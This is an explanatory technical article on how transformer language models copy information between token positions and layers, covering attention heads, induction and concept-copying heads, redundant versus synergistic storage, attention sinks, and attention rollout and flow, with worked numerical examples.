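# How information is copied across token positions and layers in transformers

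## Where information sits in a transformer, and what counts as a copy

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. Google researchers introduced the design in 2017. The variant that now dominates, the decoder-only transformer, takes a stretch of text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. To do this, it turns the text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and revises them layer after layer. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what those vectors represent and how the model computes with them, often find that they can read the same piece of information, such as which language a person in the text speaks, from many vectors at once. This makes the information harder to locate, and harder still to remove.

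### The grid of positions and layers

Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Take the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a competent model completes with "German". Researchers who study factual knowledge often use sentences of this form, and *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses many. If each word is one token (a real tokenizer may well split "Merkel" in two), the prompt has seven token positions. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, and also encodes the token's position. At this stage the vector at "Merkel" holds generic information about that token and nothing about the "Angela" before it.

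The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. A head at one position takes a weighted mix of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, projects it, and adds the result to the vector at its own position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on a single position: it expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it back. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the whole update as a sum. In slightly different letters:

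h(t,l) = h(t,l−1) + a(t,l) + m(t,l)

Here h(t,l) is the vector at position t after layer l, a(t,l) is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and m(t,l) is the output of its MLP. In most models the MLP comes after attention, so its input already includes the attention output. *The Transformer Cookbook* by Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) makes this order explicit in its two-step definition. After the last layer, an output matrix (the unembedding) turns each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The answer "German" comes only from the vector at "is".

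The running vector at one position is called the residual stream. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that all the layers use but that does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so different components can write to different subspaces without changing each other's output. Elhage and colleagues still expect heavy competition for the space, since one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

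A causal mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Attention is also the only operation that moves information between positions, as *Sightline* (2026) points out. MLPs and normalization (which rescales the stream before each component uses it) treat each position separately. The exceptions are hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers that also carry information between positions.

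We can picture the vectors in a transformer as a grid, with positions as columns and layers as rows. For the Merkel prompt in a 32-layer model, the grid has seven columns and 33 rows, counting the embeddings, for a total of 231 vectors. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) uses much the same picture, with the residual stream running vertically and attention running horizontally within each layer. The mask stops each position from receiving information from later ones, so nothing in the first four columns can depend on Merkel, but information about "mother tongue" can reach the "Merkel" column. If we reword the prompt as "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the vectors at the name can't contain anything about the question.

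Some recent models depart from this layout. *mHC* (2025) develops hyper-connections, which widen the single residual stream into several parallel ones, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four. Each cell of that model's grid holds four vectors instead of one, so a feature can be stored in more places. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that replaces the plain running sum with a weighted sum of earlier outputs. The weights are computed separately for each token and determine how strongly an early output reaches a late layer. Most research on copies concerns the standard design.

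### Four ways for a feature to turn up twice

Suppose that by layer 10 the vector at "Merkel" holds the feature "speaks German". The layer number is invented, but the location is realistic, because *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that the subject's vectors accumulate related information through the early and middle layers. How could the same feature be readable elsewhere in the grid?

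Information at a token position persists from layer to layer by default. Each layer adds its update to the stream, so the vector at layer 11 is the vector at layer 10 plus something new. A layer can still erase a feature by adding the negative of its vector. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, write that a layer only adds to the stream, without erasing what earlier layers put there, which is right about the arithmetic but too strong about the contents. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of erasure in MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. McGrath and colleagues found late MLPs that lower the score of the token that attention layers have raised, and that do so less when the attention layer is disabled.

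A layer can also rewrite a feature in another direction. A head that attends to its own position, or an MLP, may read "speaks German" along one direction of the vector and add it back along another. The stream then contains the feature twice, and a classifier tuned to the first direction may miss the second. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) works through the algebra for a simplified transformer. After two heads have acted, the stream at one position is a sum of eight embeddings, four for tokens and four for positions, and each head has rotated what it wrote into its own subspace. One token's embedding passed through both heads in turn, so it has been rotated twice. In this example, the rewriting happens while attention moves content between positions, which is probably the usual case.

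The third route carries information from one position to another through attention. A head at "is" attends to "Merkel", projects the vector there and adds the result to the stream at "is". The vector at "Merkel" doesn't change, so this is a copy, although people in the field say that heads "move" information. This copying is a large part of how models answer factual prompts. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) summarizes earlier findings on English models as three steps: the model enriches the subject's vector with related attributes, subject and relation information spreads to the last token, and attention layers extract the answer there.

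Finally, two components can compute the same feature separately. The grid's structure encourages this because a head in layer 3 can read other columns only as they are at layer 3, as Beckmann and Queloz explain in a footnote. If the "Merkel" column first represents "speaks German" in layer 10, no head in layer 3 can copy that feature, so a position where it is useful earlier has to compute it independently. Parallel heads can also duplicate work. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies several heads that each extract attributes such as sport or country from the subject's last token. Some do this regardless of what the prompt asks about, and the contributions of all these heads add up.

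Persisting, rewritten and carried copies all come from one original, so deleting that original before any component has read it removes them too. In the fourth route, the model computes the feature twice, so the two instances have separate origins and deleting one leaves the other in place.

### Redundant and distributed storage

Finding that two places are both involved in a feature does not yet show that either is a copy. They might hold half of it each. The distinction is easiest to see with a single bit. Let Y be 1 if the person speaks German and 0 if not, with even odds, and let X₁ and X₂ be what two places in the grid hold. The mutual information I(X₁;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing X₁ reduces the uncertainty about Y. The conditional mutual information I(X₂;Y|X₁) measures how much X₂ reduces it further for someone who already knows X₁. The two add up:

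I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁)

*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2011) uses small circuits to show how two places, X₁ and X₂, can hold information about a variable Y. In the redundant circuit, X₁ and X₂ both equal Y, so either one gives the full bit and the other adds nothing. In the exclusive-or circuit, X₁ is a coin flip, and X₂ matches it when Y is 0 and differs from it when Y is 1. Neither place alone gives any information about Y, but comparing the two determines Y. Griffith and Koch call this information synergistic, and it is the purest form of distributed storage.

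| What the two places hold | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | I(X₂;Y given X₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two full copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One bit split by exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two different bits, one in each place | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One bit copied in both places, a second split by exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the last two rows, Y has two bits and the figures are identical, but the third row contains no copy and the fourth contains a perfect one. These quantities can therefore identify a copy when Y is a single clean bit, but can fail when Y is anything richer. Subtracting the two single-place figures from the joint one doesn't distinguish the last two rows either. It gives −1 for the full copies and +1 for the exclusive-or, but 0 for both of these rows. Williams and Beer (2010) explain in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* that this difference,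 known as interaction information, combines redundancy and synergy, so the two can cancel.

Their own remedy defines redundancy directly, as the least information that any one source gives about each possible outcome, averaged over outcomes. Because the formula compares only amounts of information, it returns one bit of redundancy for the third row, where each place gives one bit about every outcome but the places hold different bits. Griffith and Koch use a stricter definition, in which two sources are redundant only if they reduce the same uncertainty. They proposed their own measure and noted that the field had not agreed on one.

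The two kinds of storage respond differently to damage. A bit stored as two full copies survives the loss of one, whereas losing either half of an exclusive-or pair destroys the bit. A similar contrast appears in real models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) recorded the activity of attention heads on six categories of task, scored every pair of heads for redundancy and synergy, and found the most synergistic interactions in the middle layers. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), ablating the synergistic heads does disproportionate damage on complex tasks, while redundant codes degrade gracefully. The redundancy and synergy scores cover only pairs because a decomposition over all heads at once is intractable. They also describe how the heads' activity is related over time, so they don't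 directly show whether two heads hold the same fact about Merkel.

### A copy for which reader?

Mutual information has a more basic problem here. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, under mild assumptions and with probability one, different prompts give different final vectors at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts that gave the same vector. In principle, the single vector at "is" therefore determines the whole prompt, including the name and anything that follows from the name. The final vector at every other position likewise determines the text up to that point. By Shannon's measure, every position from "Merkel" onward has a complete copy of the text so far, so we know that redundancy is total without measuring it.

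To recover the input text, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the vectors at every position, and it tries candidate tokens one after another until one fits. They leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty of recovery to the computation, since the correct answer is unique.

Researchers need a measure of information that accounts for the reader's limits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines one, predictive V-information, where V is the set of prediction methods the reader may use. In its motivating example, intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. Predictive V-information equals ordinary mutual information when the reader has no limits. Otherwise,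 computation can create usable information, which is impossible under the ordinary definition.

The tokens "Angela" and "Merkel" are enough to tell a reader who knows German politics what her native language is. A simple classifier may find little of this information in the raw embeddings, but may extract it easily after some layers of processing. So "copy" always means a second place from which a stated, limited method can extract the feature. The method is usually a linear classifier, which cannot compute an exclusive-or, so it would miss a bit stored as the exclusive-or of values in two places even if it had access to both.

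### Readable and used

A classifier of this kind is called a probe. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many prompts about people whose native language is known, saves the vector from one cell of the grid for each prompt, and trains the classifier to predict the language. If the classifier succeeds on people it has not seen, the feature is readable at that cell. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) surveys such work, including findings that a linear map can decode attributes of an entity from the stream at its name.

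A probe can read information from a vector even if the model doesn't use it. For example, a probe might well read "German" from the vector at "Merkel" after the last layer. But no attention layer remains to move information from that vector to "is", so it cannot affect the answer.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to learn what information it uses. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zeros, an average or the output from another prompt, and measure how far the score of the right answer falls. McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation because the effect varied greatly from one replacement to another. In activation patching, researchers transplant a vector from one run to another. For example, they can save the vector at "Merkel" in layer 10 while running the Merkel prompt, then insert it at "Macron" in the same layer while running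 "The mother tongue of Emmanuel Macron is". If the answer changes from "French" to "German", that vector was enough to determine it. Roughly, ablation tests whether a location is necessary for the answer, and this kind of patching tests whether it is sufficient.

Interventions have limits too. Beckmann and Queloz describe a well-known experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers found a direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and set its activation to ten times its normal maximum. The model then said that it was the bridge. Later layers clearly respond to that direction, but the experiment is weak evidence about how much they rely on it in ordinary text, where its activation is much lower.

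Copies make it easier to conclude wrongly that a model does not use a piece of information. If two places hold the same information and later layers can use either, ablating just one of them changes nothing. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the damage from ablating a middle layer, so a component with a large role in the intact model could look minor when they ablated it.

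## How attention heads copy information between positions

Only attention moves information between positions, so what the attention heads compute determines what a model can copy, to which positions, and how completely. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head's computation splits into two independent parts. One part determines which positions the head reads from, and the other determines what it takes from them and where in the residual stream it writes the result.

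### One head, step by step

Take one head in one layer, and let h(s) be the vector at position s when the layer begins. (We can ignore normalization here.) The head multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q(t) = W_Q·h(t), k(s) = W_K·h(s), v(s) = W_V·h(s)

To update position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at every position s up to and including t. It divides these scores by √d, where d is the head's width, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1:

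A(t,s) = exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d) / Σ exp(q(t)·k(s′)/√d), with the sum running over all s′ ≤ t

Finally, it adds up the values with these weights, multiplies by a fourth matrix, W_O, to return to the width of the stream, and adds the result at t:

new h(t) = h(t) + Σ A(t,s)·W_O·W_V·h(s)

The queries and keys affect only the attention weights. Once these weights are fixed, copying is linear, so a feature twice as strong at the source arrives twice as strong at the destination.

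In a small example, the Merkel prompt becomes "Angela Merkel speaks", with one token per word, and the stream holds only four numbers per position. The first number stands for "speaks German", the second marks the end of a person's name, the third indicates that the name of a language should come next, and the fourth is initially unused. The head has width 1. Its query is three times the third number, its key is the second number, its value is the first number, and it writes its output to the fourth.

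The query at "speaks" is 3. The key is 1 at "Merkel" and 0 elsewhere, so the three scores are 0, 3 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.045, 0.91 and 0.045. The value at "Merkel" is 2 and the other values are 0, so the head adds 0.91 × 2, or about 1.8, to the fourth number at "speaks".

| Position | Vector before | Weight from "speaks" | Vector after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angela | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.045 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
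| Merkel | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 0.91 | (2, 1, 0, 1) |
| speaks | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.045 | (0, 0, 1, 1.8) |

The first number at "Merkel" is still 2, so the original is intact, and "speaks" now has a copy about nine tenths as strong. But the copy is in a different direction, so a probe that reads only the first number would not detect it.

The head also made a redundant copy at "Merkel". The query there was 0, so both available positions got the same score and a weight of 0.5 each. The head then added 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the fourth number, which put a second copy of "speaks German" into a column that already had one. A head has no direct way to do nothing at a position, because its weights always add up to 1.

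### What limits a copy

Heads are much narrower than the stream. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) lists a stream width of 4,096 and a head width of 128 for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. The product W_O·W_V is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, but its rank is at most 128 because the head reduces each source vector to 128 numbers before writing to the stream. With the attention weights fixed, two source vectors can differ in 3,968 independent directions without changing what the head writes. If "speaks German" lies entirely within those directions, the head cannot copy it. But a single feature may need only one direction, so 128 dimensions have room for many features.

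The limit also applies to a whole layer. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so each group of four heads shares a value matrix. Together, the layer's heads can carry at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers from each position, so a single attention layer in this model can copy only part of a position's vector to another position.

Mixing values from different positions also loses information. A head that gives equal weight to two names writes the average of their values, and later components may be unable to recover which name had which property.

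The causal mask allows heads to copy information only to later positions. The order of the layers also limits copying, because a feature that an MLP computes in layer 10 cannot reach another position before layer 11.

A head can also copy information that an earlier head has already moved. The pair then behaves like one head whose output-value matrix is the product of theirs, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers. The number of chains of any length, including those that skip layers, grows as (H+1)^ℓ for ℓ layers of H heads, according to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. Four layers of 32 heads allow more than a million routes, though most of them may carry nothing useful. Elhage and colleagues removed the two-step routes from a two-layer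 model and saw only a small effect, but they expected such routes to matter more in larger models.

One head can copy information from one position to many others. If the queries at all later positions match the key at "Merkel", the head writes the same vector, up to a scaling factor, at each of them. With the name at position 10 of a 1,000-token text, one head in one layer could create 990 copies. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on a task that required adding a rotated version of one selected token to every position. The trained model did this broadcasting in a single layer. Its updates at the different positions were nearly multiples of one vector, so the matrix of updates had a rank of about one. They found the same pattern in the deeper layers of pretrained vision transformers, which process images and have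 no causal mask. The same algebra applies to language models, but these experiments didn't measure how often language models broadcast.

### Testing whether a head copies tokens

How can we tell from the weights alone that a head copies? Elhage and colleagues multiplied four matrices together:

M = W_U·W_O·W_V·W_E

For each attention head, the matrix M = W_U W_O W_V W_E combines the embedding matrix W_E, the head's value and output matrices W_V and W_O, and the unembedding matrix W_U. Each entry of M gives the amount by which full attention to one token raises or lowers the output score of another. A head that copies tokens should raise the score of whichever token it attends to. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries, so "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" summarizes it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens that M only multiplies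 by a number, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attention to that combination raises the scores of the same combination, which is a form of copying. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In a one-layer model without MLPs, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough to count as significant copying.

Elhage and colleagues considered this strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower a token's own score. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, suppose M has the rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, and attention to a token raises that token's own score by 1.5 on average. But attention to the first token lowers its score by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

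The test also covers only one kind of copying, from a token's embedding to that token's output score. In slightly larger models, the same researchers saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, and the test suits this kind of copying less well. It can entirely miss a head that writes information for later heads to use rather than for the output.

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

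The best-known copying circuit combines two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions "Angela Merkel" and later reaches "Angela" again. In the lower layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at "Merkel" then also encodes that the preceding token was "Angela". In the higher layer, an induction head's query at the second "Angela" matches keys that encode a preceding "Angela", so the head attends to "Merkel". It copies that token's identity to the current position and raises the score of "Merkel" as the next token.

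This circuit first copies "Angela" to the position of "Merkel". That copy directs the induction head's attention but adds nothing to the prediction itself. The induction head then copies "Merkel" to the second "Angela", which changes the prediction. The circuit needs two layers because the induction head can use the first copy only after a lower layer has written it.

Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads by analyzing the weights of a small model without MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues extended the search to larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Weights are much harder to analyze in these models, so they defined induction heads by behavior. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and its output must raise that token's score.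 Because the sequence is random, the model can't have memorized it. Researchers have since found heads with other copying roles, such as name-mover heads, which copy a person's name to the end of a sentence.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as predicting tokens late in a text better than early ones, and measured it as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. They studied 34 models during training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads appeared just as in-context learning improved sharply. In small models without MLPs, ablating these heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

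Later work narrowed the claim about the copying circuit's importance to in-context learning, though the circuit itself has held up better. Yin and Steinhardt argued in 2025 that a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. This ability is a different measure of in-context learning from a falling loss, so both findings could be right.

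### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Copying one token at a time can't explain translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Their test used a sequence of random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), then repeated the sequence up to and including the word's first token. In a second version of the prompt, they replaced everything before the repetition with other random tokens, so the model had nowhere to copy the word from. They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the position just before the word's first token in the repetition, and inserted it into the second version. If this raised the probability of "ax", the word's second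 token, the head had probably carried the whole word. The head's concept copying score was the average increase over 1,024 names and other terms. For the token copying score, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the probability of the very next token.

The two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, while concept heads attended to the last token of the next word, where earlier studies had found that models gather information about the whole word. The separation isn't perfect, since some heads in Llama-2-7b did both.

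Feucht and colleagues then ablated the top heads on each list and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or translate. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but still copied nonsense. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because the two sets of heads redundantly bring the same word to the same position in different forms.

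With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy verbatim. Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. Pythia-6.9b, which was trained on far less text than the others, showed a less clear pattern without its token heads.

The concept heads seem to carry meaning independently of language. In one experiment, researchers took the output of these heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted it into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the output of function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word's meaning.

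Heads can also carry a rule that no single token contains. Wessel studied prompts with examples of patterns such as ABA, where the third token repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. Some heads represent the rule, and others retrieve the token it picks out. Without any examples, Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. When Wessel inserted the outputs that 16 of its 208 heads had produced on a prompt with ten examples, the figure rose to 56%. In Llama 3.1-8B, the outputs of the rule heads worked about equally well whether or not the two prompts shared tokens. In Gemma and Qwen 3-4B, they worked only partly when the prompts shared no tokens, which suggests that the outputs also contain some information about specific tokens.

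### What restrains copying

The head in the worked example wrote a useless copy at "Merkel" because its weights had to add up to 1. Many heads in trained models avoid this by putting most of their weight on the first token of the text when nothing else matches. Their value vector there is close to zero, so they write almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues noticed this in induction heads that found no earlier match. Researchers now call a position that attracts attention this way an attention sink.

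We can add a sink to the example by giving the first position a fixed score of 4 for every query. We also increase the score of "Merkel" at "speaks" from 3 to 7. The useless copy at "Merkel" shrinks from 1 to about 0.04, while the useful one at "speaks" grows slightly, from 1.8 to 1.9.

Measurements in real models fit this picture. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found unusually small values at the first token, even though the stream's vector there is very large. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model. In layers 4 to 11, positions in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Zeroing the first token's embedding changed almost nothing, but replacing the code for position 1 with the code for position 2 reduced the figure to 2%. So heads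 in this model find the sink by its position, whatever token is there. Other architectures have sinks despite lacking parts of this mechanism, so they must produce them differently.

Attention weights alone are a poor measure of copying, so Elhage and colleagues, and later Feucht and colleagues, multiplied each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector. Attention rollout, a method that chains attention weights across layers, normally uses the raw weights.

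Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that training produces heads that mostly do nothing because sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions too similar. If a model had no residual stream and each layer replaced the vector at one position with the average of itself and a fixed earlier vector, the difference between the two vectors would halve at every layer. After ten layers, only about a thousandth of it would remain. A residual stream slows this process but does not rule it out. The risk should grow with the number of layers and the length of the text, so larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks.

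Barbero and colleagues tested this in three ways. In Gemma 7B, they changed one token and followed its effect on the vectors at other positions. The effect spread much further when they removed the special start token that normally serves as the sink. In Llama 3.1, their measure of sink strength rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, and longer texts led to stronger sinks. The Gemma experiment is the most direct evidence because it intervenes on the sink itself, but a model always trained with a start token might behave oddly without one for other reasons. The Llama trend fits the theory, but it comes from three models that differ in more than depth.

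Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) support part of this account in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They also found that the length of training texts affects sinks, along with the width of the heads. But they could suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, so sinks can't be indispensable. They see sinks as having a more local role, biasing some heads toward nearby words.

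Some newer models have a gate on each head's output, which lets the head write nothing. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that this removes the reason for a sink, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) takes the success of gates as causal support for the view that sinks let heads do nothing. A model probably needs some way for its heads to write very little, and a sink is one such way. That would keep the core of Barbero and colleagues' argument while explaining why models can do without sinks.

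A competing interpretation is that models use sinks to store information for later use. In a decoder-only model, the first position can't do this, because the mask prevents it from receiving anything from the rest of the text. If every text begins with the same start token, the vector there is always the same. A sink at a later position could store information, however. Fesser and colleagues found that some sinks in vision transformers had values near zero, while others broadcast a shared vector to many positions. Adding gates eliminated the sinks with near-zero values but increased the number that broadcast, so giving heads a way to write nothing does not necessarily reduce copying.

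## Tracing the routes of information through attention

Attention weights give an incomplete map of where information goes, though researchers have often used them as one because they are easy to extract and plot. The weights leave out the size of the vectors that a head moves and the residual stream, which keeps each position's own content whatever the heads do. In the worked example above, the head at "Merkel" gave half its weight to "Angela" but got nothing from it, because the value there was 0.

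*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) accounted for vector size by measuring the length of the vector a head moves, ‖A(t,s)·W_O·W_V·h(s)‖. It studied BERT-base, a 12-layer model that has no causal mask and so reads text in both directions. The model's heads give much of their attention to the separator, a marker at the end of each passage, but the vectors they take from it are so short that it contributes little. Separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), but ordinary tokens showed almost no such relation (−0.06).

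Decoder-only models have the same problem with attention sinks, whose value vectors are close to zero. Barbero and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the start token on a typical prompt. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tested whether these small value vectors matter. It set the first token's value to zero in heads that gave that token more than 75% of their attention, and concluded that the value had carried no useful content there.

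Copies make the weights ambiguous in another way. If two positions have identical value vectors, a head can split its weight between them in any proportion without changing its output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that when a text is more than one token longer than the head's width, infinitely many patterns of weights give the same output. BERT's heads have a width of 64, so this applies to any text of 66 tokens or more.

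### Attention rollout and attention flow

By layer 10, the vector at "Merkel" contains content from other tokens, so a head that attends to it isn't attending to the word alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. Both start from the matrix A of a layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads, and allow for the residual stream by mixing A equally with the identity matrix I:

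B = 0.5(A + I)

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last, R = B_L···B₂·B₁. Each row of R supposedly gives each input token's share of the vector at one position.

Suppose that in every layer of the earlier example, "Angela Merkel speaks", each token attends only to the one before it, except "Angela", which attends to itself. The rows of A are then (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The table shows the shares of "Angela", "Merkel" and "speaks", in that order, at each position.

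| Position | After one layer | After two layers | After ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angela | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Merkel | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.999, 0.001, 0) |
| speaks | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | (0.989, 0.010, 0.001) |

In the second layer, "speaks" combines half of its own first-layer mixture with half of the mixture at "Merkel". A quarter of the result comes from "Angela", a token "speaks" never attends to. After two layers, the last position therefore looks like a mixture of everything before it. After ten, all three positions look like copies of "Angela".

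This convergence comes largely from the multiplication. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measure how different the rows are with a classical quantity, half the largest total difference between any two rows. In our example it falls from 1 after one layer to 0.75 after two and about 0.01 after ten. They prove that when this number is small, every row is close to the average row, and they point out that uniform rows alone are not evidence that the model has learned anything. With a causal mask, the common row also puts more weight on the start of the text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that each token's context converges exponentially toward the first token as layers are added.

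Attention sinks make this much worse. If every position gave 80% of its attention to the start token in every layer, each multiplication by B would reduce the share attributed to other tokens to 60% of its previous value. After ten layers, rollout would attribute more than 99% of every vector to the start token, even though that token contributes almost nothing.

Attention flow uses the same matrices as rollout but measures how much information could have reached a position, rather than estimating how much did. It treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe and scores an input token by the maximum flow between it and the position of interest. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. With two layers, the flows from "speaks" to the three inputs are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, twice the rollout shares. A third layer cuts the rollout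 share of "speaks" in its own vector from 0.25 to 0.125, but the corresponding flow stays at 0.5.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that they had trained to predict whether a sentence's verb should be singular or plural. To measure each input word's importance, they replaced it with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this measure, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations were much weaker for a pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, where a gradient-based measure of importance gave 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

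Neither model had a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favor early tokens in a decoder unless researchers corrected for it. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a decoder and tested it on a question-answering dataset. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for a method that suppresses attention to chosen tokens and measures the effect on the output. Attention flow took too much computation to test. The computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so a text twice as long takes 16 times as much.

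### Weighing the vectors themselves

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measured the actual proportions. It split the output of a layer's attention part, including the residual stream and normalization, into one vector from other positions and one from the position itself. The share from other positions is the first vector's length divided by the sum of both lengths.

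In BERT-base, this share averaged 18.8%, far below the 48.6% that rollout's formula gives for the same model. It ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% depending on the token and the layer. RoBERTa-base, a similar model, averaged 16.2%. Deeper models mixed less in each layer, from 37% in the smallest BERT to 15% in BERT-large.

These percentages cover one layer's attention at a time and exclude the MLPs. Brunner and colleagues used a method called hidden token attribution to measure how much each input token contributes to a later vector through all the layers in between, including their MLPs. For a vector at a given position and layer, they computed how strongly it responds to a tiny change in each input embedding (the size of the gradient), then divided each response by the sum of all the responses. In BERT-base, a token's own embedding accounted for 30.6% of the total response at its position after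 the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

| Method, applied to BERT-base | Span | Own token | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | one layer | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| Weights times vector lengths | one layer | 14.8% | 85.2% |
| Rollout's formula | one layer | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| Vector lengths with residual stream and normalization | one layer | 81.2% | 18.8% |
| Hidden token attribution | input to layer 1 | 30.6% | 69.4% |
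| Hidden token attribution | input to layer 12 | 10.7% | 89.3% |

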